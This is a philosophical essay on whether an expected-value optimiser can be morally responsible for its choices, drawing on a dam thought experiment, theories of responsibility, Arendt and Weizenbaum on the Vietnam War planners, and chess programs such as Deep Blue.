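# Whether an expected-value optimiser can be morally responsible for what it chooses

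## What an optimiser is and what responsibility requires

An expected-value optimiser is an agent that scores each option by its probable results and takes the one with the highest score. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a computer program. An agent is morally responsible for an act when others can properly praise or blame the agent for it. Decision theorists study optimisers and moral philosophers study responsibility, mostly in separate literatures. Both subjects apply when someone settles a matter of life and death by calculation, as health services do when they put a price on a year of life.

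Suppose an optimiser takes an option that kills people because it calculates that this option has the highest expected value. On one view, the optimiser has decided to kill them and must answer for it. On a rival view, it has only computed, and whoever chose its inputs or put it in charge must answer instead. Computing here means producing an output fixed by a rule and its inputs. Deciding means settling what to do in a way that lets others ask the agent to answer for it. By these definitions, one process could be both computing and deciding, and the dispute is about whether any process is.

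### What goes into the calculation

The expected value of an option is the sum, over its possible results, of each result's probability times its value. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

EV(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × V(o)

Here Pₐ(o) is the probability of the outcome if the agent performs *a*, and V(o) is a number for how good the outcome is. Decision theorists usually speak of expected utility and call V the agent's utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

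An agent needs four things to do this sum and act on it. The first is a list of options, since the agent can't choose an option that isn't on the list. The second is a set of probabilities, which may be the agent's own degrees of confidence, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants; the formula works with any of them. The third is a value for each possible outcome. The fourth is a rule for choosing, because scoring the options doesn't select one. The optimiser's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. A very cautious agent might instead choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities.

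The values must measure how far apart the outcomes are as well as rank them. Suppose the walker scores getting wet at 2, carrying the umbrella at 4 and walking free and dry at 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice reverses. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes the advice, so the unit and zero point can be chosen freely.

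The formula also leaves open what the agent values. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models artificial agents as expected-utility maximisers and notes that this assumption is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. The assumption concerns how an agent pursues its goals, so an optimiser may aim to save lives or to make money.

### A dam with a 1% chance of collapse

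Weeks of rain have filled the reservoir behind a dam. If the dam's keeper opens the gates, the released water will certainly kill 100 people in a village beside the relief channel. If the keeper leaves the gates shut, there is a 1% chance that the dam will give way and kill 50,000 people in a city on the main river. Opening the gates removes the danger to the city, and there is no time to evacuate anyone.

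| | Wall too weak to hold (1%) | Wall strong enough (99%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gates | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep them shut | 50,000 | 0 | 500 |

An agent that minimises expected deaths opens the gates, since 100 expected deaths are fewer than 500. It does so knowing that if it kept the gates shut, there would be a 99% chance that the wall would hold and nobody would die.

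Other agents want a larger margin before they kill. Let the exchange ratio, *k*, be the number of expected deaths an agent must avoid for each death it causes before it accepts the act. The keeper then opens the gates only if 500 > 100k. A keeper with k = 1 opens them, but a keeper with k = 10 keeps them shut, because it would need to avoid more than 1,000 expected deaths. If the probability of collapse is *p*, keeping the gates shut leads to 50,000p expected deaths, so a keeper is indifferent when 50,000p = 100k, or p = 0.002k. That is 0.2% for k = 1 and 2% for k = 10. When the risk is between those two figures, the keepers disagree about what to do even though they agree about every fact, and a better forecast will end the disagreement only if it moves the risk out of that range.

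The keeper with k = 1 relies on more than arithmetic, just as the keeper with k = 10 does. Both do the same multiplication and get the same expected deaths, 100 and 500. "Minimise expected deaths" means trading these deaths one for one, which sets the threshold at k = 1, and nothing in the multiplication determines that ratio. The choice of k also affects the decision, unlike a choice of unit. Scoring every death as ten would change nothing, but scoring only the deaths the keeper causes as ten is enough to keep the gates shut.

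A defender of k = 1 can reply that the figure is not arbitrary because it follows from giving every life the same weight, but this inference also needs the premise that the difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one does not matter. The keeper with k = 10 rejects that premise, yet may still give every life the same weight, and would ask for the same margin if the villagers and the city people changed places. Many consequentialists accept the premise, though their opponents reject it. It may well be true, but it is a moral premise, and others can ask anyone who relies on it to defend it.

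Formally, even the keeper with k = 10 can count as an optimiser. If the description of each outcome records who caused the deaths, a utility function can assign −10 to each death the keeper causes and −1 to each other death. Opening the gates then scores −1,000 and keeping them shut scores −500. A pure optimiser is the special case with k = 1. Threshold deontologists forbid some acts, even when they would lead to a better result, until the stakes pass a certain point. A much higher k can express a simple version of this view. A pure optimiser is also risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of 50,000 deaths the same as 500 certain deaths.

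### Control, knowledge and tracing

Whatever the keeper does, the rain, the motor that lifts the gates and the keeper's hand may all contribute to the deaths. This is causal responsibility, which is not enough for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person may not be blameworthy for it. Legal responsibility depends on the rules of a jurisdiction. A statute may make a dam's owner pay for flood damage that the owner could not have prevented, and may attach no penalty to conduct that nearly everyone condemns. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates retrospective responsibility from prospective responsibility, such as the duties that come with a dam keeper's post before anything has gone wrong.

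Philosophers usually set two conditions for retrospective moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the act originate in the agent without outside compulsion, and the epistemic condition requires that the agent be aware of what it is doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle already had both. The encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button in a fitness centre and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. On a first account, John is blameworthy only if he is aware that he is starting the treadmill with Mary on it, that this is wrong or has the features that make it wrong, that someone may get hurt, and that he could leave the button alone. Philosophers have challenged parts of this list, and some doubt that blame requires awareness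 at all.

An optimiser seems well placed to meet much of the knowledge condition, because it cannot apply the formula without representing its options and their possible results. It is harder to show that it grasps the moral significance of its act. Some philosophers require a belief that the act is wrong, and others require only awareness of what makes it wrong, such as the harm to Mary. A program whose table lists 100 deaths has a record of the relevant feature, but the knowledge condition does not settle whether such a record amounts to awareness of anything.

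Ignorance excuses an agent only if the agent is not to blame for it. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, he may be to blame for Mary's injury because of that earlier act. Tracing blame to earlier acts matters a great deal for calculations, because many of the possible mistakes lie in the inputs. Had the true risk of collapse been 0.1%, the expected deaths with the gates shut would have been 50, and even a keeper with k = 1 should have left them shut. If the keeper copied the 1% from a form that nobody had checked, the blame may lie with the keeper for copying it, or with the person who filled in the form. Michael Zimmerman and other philosophers take tracing much further. Suppose John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew then that it was wrong, or his ignorance came from an earlier act that he knew was wrong. Blameworthy acts may then be much rarer than people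 think.

### Attributability and accountability

An agent can meet some standards of responsibility and fail others. Gary Watson argued in 1996 that responsibility has two faces, attributability and accountability. In Levy's summary in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to an agent when it expresses who the agent is and where the agent stands on questions of value. The agent is accountable for the act when others can fairly impose sanctions for it. Watson separates the two because sanctions raise questions of fairness. For example, a person from a brutal home may act cruelly out of values that are their own. The cruelty is attributable to them, but full blame may be unfair if their circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard to learn anything better.

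An optimiser's acts are attributable to it in a thin sense, because they follow its utility function exactly. But that function may express someone else's values. A keeper who holds k = 1 as a conviction and opens the gates acts on their own values, while one who looks up k in a manual acts at least partly on the values of the manual's writers. Accountability requires more than attributability, and it is unclear what would make a sanction fair or unfair to a program.

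Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues for three kinds of responsibility. In his later theory, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability its judgment, and accountability its regard for others. Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, holds that answerability is the only kind. On her account, an agent is responsible for something if it is in principle open to a demand to justify it, and that demand makes sense only for things that reflect the agent's evaluative judgments. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can at most be asking for an explanation, not a justification. Shoemaker's counterexample is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless.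 He thinks her care reflects on who she is, though she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith replies that a mother who had given the boy up at birth would probably not feel the same, so the care does rest on reasons, which come from a shared history. She admits she sees no way to settle their disagreement over such cases.

Smith's contrast between explaining and justifying is useful for optimisers. The record of the calculation completely explains why the gates opened: 500 was more than 100. The villagers' relatives would be asking why that comparison should have settled the matter, and they need someone prepared to defend k = 1 to answer them. Smith regards accountability as answerability in cases where the agent has broken an obligation to others. In this broad sense, it includes the demand for an answer as well as blame and sanction.

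Since P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), philosophers have also distinguished two ways of escaping blame. A keeper whose gauge gave a false reading has an excuse, but others can still demand proper care from them. A small child at the controls is exempt, because nobody can reasonably demand such care from a child that young. Strawson thought that people take an objective attitude towards exempt agents and look for ways to manage or train them. Engineers ordinarily take much the same attitude towards a faulty program.

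### Responsiveness to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have given the most influential account of control in terms of reasons. They call the control that responsibility requires guidance control. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) gives their definition: an agent exercises guidance control of an act if and only if the act comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the process that leads to the act, such as ordinary deliberation. To be moderately responsive, it must be regularly receptive, which means that over a range of possible situations the agent recognises sufficient reasons to do otherwise, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern. It must also be weakly reactive, which means that in at least one possible situation the agent does otherwise for such a reason.

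The pattern requirement excludes agents who respond to reasons inconsistently. Someone who buys a concert ticket for $50, and would recognise that $5 million was too much but not that $6 million was, has no intelligible grasp of reasons about price. A pure optimiser is never inconsistent like this. At the dam, it keeps the gates shut when the risk of collapse is 0.1% and opens them at 1% and at 3%. Its responses to reasons about numbers of deaths are more consistent than most people's.

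An optimiser may still not be receptive to enough kinds of reason. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who sees everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. If he slaps you, he seems not to be responsible, since he could not recognise the reason against it, yet his mechanism passes both of Fischer and Ravizza's tests. One could reply that his pattern of recognising reasons is too strange to be understandable, but then he would not be responsible for slapping anyone else either, which also seems wrong. The case still works if Tony recognises every kind of reason except pain.

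An optimiser whose utility function has no term for some consideration is in Tony's position. Suppose that the authority running the dam once promised the villagers never to flood them. If the function counts only deaths, the output would be the same however strong the promise was. If Todd and Tognazzini are right, the optimiser is not responsible for ignoring the promise, though whoever wrote the function may be. A consequentialist will object that the promise matters only through its effects, and that an optimiser whose function includes all the effects has missed nothing. So whether an optimiser responds to the reasons there are depends partly on which moral theory is correct.

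The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer (2006) says in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that people make a mechanism their own by coming to believe, usually through moral education, that their choices affect the world and that they can fairly be praised and blamed for them. A person who adopts expected value as a policy can have these beliefs about the policy. The formula doesn't supply them, so a program would have to acquire them in some other way.

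### When the output could not have been different

An optimiser can produce only one output from given inputs if none of its options tie, and this can seem reason enough to deny that it is responsible. Causal determinism is the thesis that everything that happens is the inevitable result of the past and the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism as the view that free will is compatible with determinism. Philosophers often state it as a view about moral responsibility instead. Incompatibilists deny that determinism is compatible with either. Peter van Inwagen, an incompatibilist, argues that nobody has any say over the remote past or the laws of nature, so if our acts follow from these, we have no say over our acts.

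Compatibilists reply that a person whose choices have causes may still act as they choose, which a prisoner in chains cannot do. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt added an example in which Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and stands ready to interfere with his deliberation if he wavers. Jones performs the act for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics ask how Black can know in advance what Jones will do. If he can know because determinism is true, incompatibilists will not grant that Jones is responsible, and if determinism is false, Jones may have had an alternative. Fischer accepts the example's conclusion and holds that determinism is compatible with responsibility even if it removes every alternative, a position he calls semicompatibilism.

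A compatibilist would not clear an optimiser of responsibility just because a rule and its inputs determine its output. An incompatibilist could, but would have to do the same for human beings if their choices are also determined. Adding a random number generator would not make the optimiser any more responsible. Fischer points out that the possibility of a different result is not the ability to bring one about. A keeper who opened the gates on the roll of a die would have no more control over the flood than one who followed the formula.

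### Judging acts and choosing them

Consequentialism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, is the claim that whether an act is morally right depends only on consequences. This is a test of acts, and it leaves open how people should choose them. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate. The usual reasons for favouring rules are that calculation takes time, people bend figures towards what they want, and others need to know what to expect of them. Hooker observes that act-consequentialists, who judge each act by its own consequences, give rules no part in what makes an act right, and he thinks combining this view with a rule-based procedure can be problematic. Decision theorists also separate the test from the procedure. The encyclopedia's article *Decision Theory*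 treats maximising expected utility as a way of assessing what decision procedures produce, and says rational people need only act as if they maximised.

A dam keeper with a standing order to open the gates when the water reaches a red mark may take the option with the highest expected value every time without calculating anything. The engineers who placed the mark may have done the calculation, possibly decades earlier. A keeper who calculates expected values at the dam may get them wrong.

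The test can judge an act by its actual consequences or by its expected value, a distinction Hooker also draws. Suppose the keeper opens the gates, the village drowns, and inspectors later find that the wall would have held. The act was wrong judged by its actual consequences, but right judged by its expected value, for someone who accepts k = 1. Neither verdict settles whether the keeper is to blame. That depends on what the keeper knew and could control, and on whether the keeper had ever considered any reason for trading the village against the city at one for one.

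## The Vietnam war planners and the claim that calculating is not deciding

US officials planning the Vietnam War often expressed aims and risks as percentages. In 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, listed what the United States was fighting for. He gave 70% to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would hurt its reputation as a guarantor, 20% to keeping South Vietnam and the adjacent territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% to a better, freer life for the South Vietnamese. Another document gave a 70% chance of reform in the Saigon government and a 30% chance that the United States would end up like the French, who had lost their own war there in 1954. These figures became public in 1971, when newspapers published parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that Robert McNamara had commissioned as secretary of defense. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt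 discussed them that November in "Lying in Politics", an essay for The New York Review of Books.

The 70/30 odds are probabilities, and evidence about Vietnam could correct them. McNaughton's percentages are weights in a utility function, measuring how much each aim matters, and he could not have learned from intelligence reports which weights to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that fighting on had a 60% chance of saving the US reputation, a 50% chance of holding the territory and a 30% chance of bringing the South Vietnamese a freer life, while for a negotiated exit the chances were 30%, 40% and 60%. With McNaughton's weights, fighting on scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.55, and the exit scores 0.35. If reputation and freedom swap weights, fighting on scores 0.37 and the exit 0.53.

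Arendt thought he had probably written the list to bring some order to the debate over why the country was in Vietnam, and she found it refreshingly honest. But she objected to the habit of mind behind such figures. Many of the planners had come from universities and think tanks, some with training in game theory and systems analysis, and she called them "problem-solvers", a phrase she took from the journalist Neil Sheehan. Their memos sometimes gave her the impression that a computer had replaced the decision makers in Southeast Asia. The problem-solvers, she wrote, "did not judge, they calculated". They translated whatever they met into numbers, worked out results from them, and trusted this procedure more than the mind's ability to learn from experience.

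Arendt also thought that working in percentages kept the planners unaware of the misery that napalm, defoliation and relocation programmes would cause. Yet some of them had figures for it. McNamara wrote that "killing or seriously injuring a thousand non-combatants a week" was not a pretty picture. According to Arendt, the planners did recognise a limit on American deaths, which was the number the public would stand, perhaps not many more than died in traffic accidents. McNaughton's list has no entry for Vietnamese deaths, though some might count under the 10%. Like Todd and Tognazzini's Tony, an optimiser with only the first two aims could not see one person's pain as a reason. It would count the deaths only if they damaged the reputation of the United States or its hold on the territory.

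### Favourable odds and enormous losses

In one of the memos, an official judged that a certain action was less likely than not to lead to general war. Arendt replied that nobody could choose the action on that ground even if the odds against war were 80/20, "because of the enormity and incalculable quality of the risk". She said the same of the 70/30 odds about Saigon.

Expected value already takes the size of a possible loss into account, so the enormity of a loss is no objection to calculating it. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of a gain G and a 20% chance of a loss L. Its expected value is 0.8G − 0.2L, which is positive only if L is less than four times G. A general war is far more than four times as bad as a somewhat stronger government in Saigon is good, so an optimiser would refuse the bet. If the chances were 70% and 30%, it would refuse any loss greater than about 2.3 times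 the gain. A planner who acts because a good outcome is more likely than a bad one is ignoring how good or bad those outcomes would be, and so is not calculating expected value.

Arendt's comparison with a gambler also fits the formula. She wrote that a loss may mean utter ruin for the gambler, while a win brings an improvement he could do without. Suppose he can stake his entire savings of $10,000 on an 80% chance of doubling them. The bet is favourable in dollars, since it would leave him with $16,000 on average. But if having nothing is worth 0 to him, having $10,000 is worth 90 and having $20,000 is worth 100, then the bet is worth 80 and he should keep his money.

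Incalculability is harder to deal with. If the loss could be anything from one to a hundred times the gain G, the expected value at odds of eighty to twenty runs from 0.6G down to −19.2G, and the advice depends on which figure someone picks. A decision theorist can reply that officials have to act anyway, and that a rough estimate is better than none. If officials refused every option whose worst result nobody could measure, they might have none left, since withdrawal had its own dangers. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that a person has to choose the estimate before the formula can give an answer, and that is where Arendt's demand for judgment is strongest.

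### Weizenbaum on computers in the same war

Arendt used the computer as a figure of speech, but the war also involved real computers. Joseph Weizenbaum was an MIT computer scientist best known for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. His paper *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) discusses target selection systems in Vietnam and war games in the Pentagon. Teams of programmers built such systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time the systems came into use. No single person or small team then understood how the systems worked. Officials therefore acted on criteria that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody could change a system much without a serious risk of breaking it.

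Weizenbaum contrasted these patchworks with Mathlab, a mathematics program. Someone who rejects one of Mathlab's results must either suspect a programming error or disagree with a particular mathematical theory. Weizenbaum recalled that his father used to invoke the ultimate authority by saying "it is written". He could then read the text, imagine a human author, infer the author's values and perhaps disagree. The Pentagon's systems, he wrote, had "no authors" in this sense, so people had nothing to argue with.

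Weizenbaum concluded that "responsibility has altogether evaporated". Yet later in the article he says that computer scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for their actions and the consequences, and he calls it thoroughly immoral to say that somebody else would otherwise do the work. Taken literally, these statements conflict, but they are consistent if people were no longer willing or able to answer for the systems and still had a duty to do so. He gives no details of any particular targeting system, so the article is better evidence of how people can lose track of responsibility than of how often they did so in Vietnam.

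In 1976 Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. In the introduction, which the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted, he quotes Arendt on the planners and complains that people had come to see even murderous wars as problems for professional problem-solvers. In a passage quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right. His main claim is that nobody should give them such tasks, because they would always reach their answers on bases that no human being should be willing to accept.

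The book is also a source of the distinction between deciding and choosing. In dusan's summary on Monoskop, *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2010), deciding is a computational activity that could eventually be programmed. Choice comes from judgment, which can take account of emotions and compare unlike things without first quantifying them. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) reads Weizenbaum in much the same way, contrasting the calculation behind a computer's binary decision with the judgment behind a person's moral choice. Under the definitions used here, however, his "deciding" is computing, and his "choosing" is closer to deciding.

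*Wisdom and Machines* (Angus 1979), a review of Weizenbaum's book, objects that he explains the defects of calculation without explaining what judgment is. Angus warns that unless someone explains what judgment consists of, people will stay with technique, because the alternative is faith in something undefined. An example in the review suggests part of an answer. Apples and oranges can be added together if they are counted as pieces of fruit, but no rule of arithmetic determines whether to count them that way. McNaughton made a choice of this kind when he put his country's reputation and other people's freedom on one scale.

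Someone must also draw up the list of options before any calculation can start. Arendt complained that planners usually offered three options, two undesirable extremes and a "logical" middle course, which diverted attention from many real possibilities. Lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describe a similar case from Weizenbaum's book. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but thought that opposing it on moral grounds was not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead.

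### Whether a rule can leave anything to decide

Arendt and Weizenbaum complained that calculation had replaced judgment where judgment was needed. That complaint does not require the stronger claim that nobody decides anything when a rule settles the answer. Jacques Derrida, a French philosopher, came close to the stronger claim in "Force of Law", a 1989 lecture. He argued that a judge who only applies a rule may rule lawfully but has not freely decided anything, because the ruling only carries out a calculable process. To decide, the judge must go through what Derrida called the undecidable, where no rule guarantees the answer and the judge must still give one. Derrida still wanted judges to heed the law and calculate, but he thought calculation could never complete the decision.

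Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and cybernetician, made a similar point as a paradox in a lecture at about the same time, saying that we can decide only questions that are in principle undecidable. Whether a large number is divisible by two is a decidable question, because the rules of arithmetic already determine the answer. One of his examples of an undecidable question was how the universe began. He held that people are free to choose an answer to such a question and are responsible for their choice.

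Once the dam keeper accepts the 1% risk and trades deaths one for one, the choice is already settled. By von Foerster's test, the keeper could only have decided something earlier, perhaps in adopting k = 1. But many consequentialists think that the correct moral theory settles k too. If they are right, and if a theory counts as a rule, then by the same test the keeper didn't decide the value of k either.

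The stronger claim also implies, oddly, that someone who wades into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, recognising that every reason favours doing so, decides less than someone who chooses between two equally good films. Derrida could answer that reasons are not rules, and that seeing what a situation calls for always takes a fresh judgment. The rescuer would then have made a decision, but the claim would be weaker, because it would allow people to decide even when every reason favours one option.

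Ruth Chang, a philosopher who works on hard choices, makes a narrower claim. She says that two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose someone cannot rank a career in law against a career in philosophy. If the two were equally good, an extra $500 a year for the lawyer would make law better, so if the extra money does not settle the choice, they were not equally good. Chang holds that when options are on a par, people can give themselves a reason to take one by committing to it. She does not hold that these are the only real decisions. Critics reply that one career may be better even if the person cannot tell which, or that "better" is vague in such cases.

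If parity exists, an optimiser cannot represent it, because it gives each option one number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A person torn between a country's reputation and a people's freedom could still write down 70% and 10%, but the figures would express a commitment, and no prior fact would make them correct.

### The argument in premises

People who say that an optimiser only computes usually rely on something like this argument:

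1. An agent decides to do something only if its rule and inputs leave open what it will do.
2. Unless options tie, an optimiser's rule and inputs leave nothing open.
3. So, unless options tie, an optimiser does not decide what to do.
4. An agent is responsible for an act only if it decided on the act, or on something earlier that led to it.
5. So, unless options tie, an optimiser is responsible for what it does only if it decided on something earlier, such as its rule or its inputs.

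The first premise is the contested one. Derrida and von Foerster would accept some version of it, while a compatibilist can reply that deciding is itself a kind of computing. Doubts about whether programs decide need not rely on this premise. McCall (2020) argues in *Decision* that human beings and the higher animals differ from other creatures in being able to weigh courses of action and then decide on one. That claim concerns the ability to deliberate, which an agent might have even if its reasons fix the result.

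Even if premise 1 is true, the argument does not clear the planners. Neither McNaughton's weights nor the planners' practice of relying on numbers came from a calculation, so step 5 leaves the planners responsible for at least those earlier decisions. Arendt did not offer her remark as an excuse, either. We can ask people who could have judged why they only calculated. But the same remark would count in favour of a program that could never have judged, and we would instead question whoever gave it the task.

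### Calculation with the facts left out

The planners also calculated badly, and much of the evidence is in Arendt's own essay. In 1961 the intelligence services estimated that 80–90% of about 17,000 Viet Cong, the insurgents in the South, were local recruits, and found little evidence that they relied on supplies from outside. One theory behind the bombing of North Vietnam was that cutting off outside support would end the revolt. On the 1961 figures, even complete success would have deprived the insurgents of at most a fifth of their fighters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not expect the bombing to be decisive. When President Johnson asked in 1964 whether the rest of Southeast Asia would fall if North Vietnam took control of Laos and South Vietnam, the CIA answered that probably no country would quickly fall, except perhaps Cambodia.

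The planners failed by the optimiser's own standards when they set these reports aside, because a planner who wants good results should use the best evidence available. They also changed their aims as the war went on, and an agent that replaces its aims whenever it fails to reach them is not maximising anything. They first meant the bombing to support morale in the South, then to make Hanoi restrain the insurgents. From 1965 they spoke less of victory and more of convincing the enemy that he could not win, and later of avoiding a humiliating defeat.

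One episode counts against blaming calculation. Arendt reports that the decision to bomb North Vietnam went against the advice of McNamara's systems analysts. One of the chief rationales came from Walt Rostow, an adviser to Johnson, who argued that Ho Chi Minh now had an industrial complex to protect and was no longer a guerrilla with nothing to lose. Rostow treated a possibility as a fact. North Vietnam had too little industry for limited air attacks to break its government's will, so the analysts gave better advice. Arendt admits that Rostow's kind of reasoning lacked the rigour of game theory and systems analysis. She traces both kinds of reasoning to an inability or unwillingness to learn from experience, but the analysts' advice on the bombing is not a good example of that fault.

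Arendt's better reply is that the planners ignored the facts because of their aims. They wanted to project an image of American power and treated Vietnam as a test case, so they had little reason to study the country itself. If so, bad judgment about ends produced the bad calculation. But this explanation is incomplete, because even someone who cares only about an image needs to know how people will react to it. Richard Barnet, whom Arendt quotes, concluded that the officials had misjudged every one of their audiences, and they failed even at the aim to which McNaughton gave 70%.

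### McNamara and the problem of many hands

McNamara, who left the Pentagon in 1968, wrote in his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995) that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong" about Vietnam and owed future generations an explanation. He called it an error "not of values and intentions but of judgment and capabilities". He thus accepted that the planners had to answer for the war, and he agreed with Arendt that their judgment had failed. But he denied that they had cared about the wrong things, although McNaughton's weights are evidence that some of them had.

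McNamara was franker about the Second World War when Errol Morris interviewed him for the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003). He had analysed the efficiency of bombing raids on Japan in 1945, and he told Morris that he had been part of a mechanism that in a sense recommended the firebombing of Tokyo. He said that he and General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the raids, had behaved as war criminals. When Morris asked who was responsible for the Vietnam War, McNamara said the president was, though he did not want to put it on Johnson alone. He declined to discuss whether he felt guilty about Vietnam.

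In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the difficulty behind Morris's question "the problem of many hands". Many officials contribute to a government's policies in different ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. In Vietnam, analysts estimated risks, McNaughton drafted memos, McNamara made recommendations, Johnson gave orders and pilots dropped the bombs. Each of them could point to someone else whose part mattered more. Several of them may still meet the conditions for blame, which distinguishes this problem from a responsibility gap, where nobody does.

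Thompson argued that each official should answer personally for what he or she contributed, allowing for ignorance and compulsion. He rejected two simple solutions. Under a hierarchical model, the person at the top is responsible even for what subordinates did without that person's knowledge or control. Under a collective model, everyone involved is to blame, or the organisation as a whole is, which ignores the difference between officials who pressed for a policy and officials who fought it. Thompson also argued that an adviser is not excused because the president was free to reject the advice, and that an official is not excused because a replacement would have done the same. Weizenbaum called this last excuse immoral when programmers made it.

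By this standard, McNamara is responsible for his recommendations and Johnson for his orders, and blaming one need not reduce the blame on the other. Ignorance would be a weak excuse for either, given the intelligence reports. Compulsion would be a weak excuse too, because at least one senior official advised against the war from inside the government. In 1965 George Ball, the under-secretary of state, told Johnson that the country was pouring its resources down the drain in the wrong place and recommended immediate withdrawal.

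## Chess programs and the reply that deciding is a kind of computing

A chess program picks its moves by a rule, and in the simplest programs the rule and the position determine the move. If Derrida was right that nobody decides by only applying a rule, such a program never decides what to play. Many philosophers and computer scientists reply that deciding is itself a kind of computing. Chess is a good test of that reply because programmers can write down every step a program takes to choose a move.

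### How a program searches for a move

A chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own answers to those replies. A diagram of all these lines of play is called a game tree. A typical position in the middle of a game has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side produces about 1.5 million lines. No program can follow every line to the end of the game, so programs stop at some depth and score the positions they have reached. A simple scoring rule counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and adjusts the total for things like king safety. A positive score favours the program.

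Suppose the program can either castle, which moves its king to safety, or take a bishop with its queen. The opponent has two replies to each move, and the search stops there.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bishop | Traps the queen | −6 |
| Take the bishop | Overlooks the trap | +3 |
| Castle | Exchanges knights | +0.5 |
| Castle | Advances a pawn | +1 |

The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score. That makes taking the bishop worth −6 and castling worth +0.5, so the program castles. Programmers call this way of scoring moves backing the scores up the tree. In a deeper tree, the program repeats the step at every level, taking the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is. Once it has scored castling at +0.5 and found the reply that traps the queen, it can skip the other replies to the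 capture.

This procedure, known as minimax, is a special case of maximising expected value in which the program treats the opponent's best reply as certain. A program that allowed for the opponent's mistakes might choose differently. If the opponent overlooks the trap with probability *q*, taking the bishop has an expected score of 3q − 6(1 − q). That is more than 0.5 when q is above about 72%, so an optimiser that assigned q a higher value than that would take the bishop.

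### Who beat Kasparov

In February 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in the first game of a match that Kasparov went on to win. Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, credits that game to the program, because it found the winning moves and its principal designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, did not. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue used a move to capture a distant pawn because it had calculated that it had time. Dennett thinks Hsu and the grandmasters watching would never have dared to do this. He says people may congratulate the designers, but only as they might congratulate Kasparov's teachers when Kasparov wins.

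Dennett calls Deep Blue an intentional system, which means that people can predict and explain what it does by attributing to it beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. In the example above, the program castled because it wanted to keep its queen and believed that the capture would lose it. This explanation is short and correct, and it would help an opponent predict the next move.

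The comparison with Kasparov's teachers works better for Deep Blue's moves than for its aim. Kasparov could have rejected his teachers' advice or given up chess, but Deep Blue could not reject the aim of winning or the scoring rule its designers had given it. The capture of the pawn was its own in the sense that nobody else had worked it out, but the values behind the capture came from IBM. Working out the move is enough for the kind of credit people give to skill, since people admire a combination without asking where the player's wish to win came from. Blame for a death usually depends more on the values behind the act.

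### Choosing as comparing consequences

Long before anyone built a chess computer, philosophers had argued that free choice requires the choice to be determined. In *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, Hobart (1934) argues that someone who says "How selfish of me!" is attributing the act to a trait of their own. If nothing about the person determined the act, it shows nothing about them, and they have no more reason to reproach themselves than if their legs had carried them somewhere they did not want to go. Hobart concludes that a person is less free to the extent that their act is undetermined.

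Hobart compares his opponents to German villagers who nodded as their pastor explained how every part of a locomotive worked, and then asked whether there was a horse inside. He thinks people make the same mistake when they hear a full account of someone's wishes and reasoning and then ask where the self is that decides. He similarly takes "I could have chosen otherwise" to mean that I would have done so if I had wanted to, and that nothing stood in the way.

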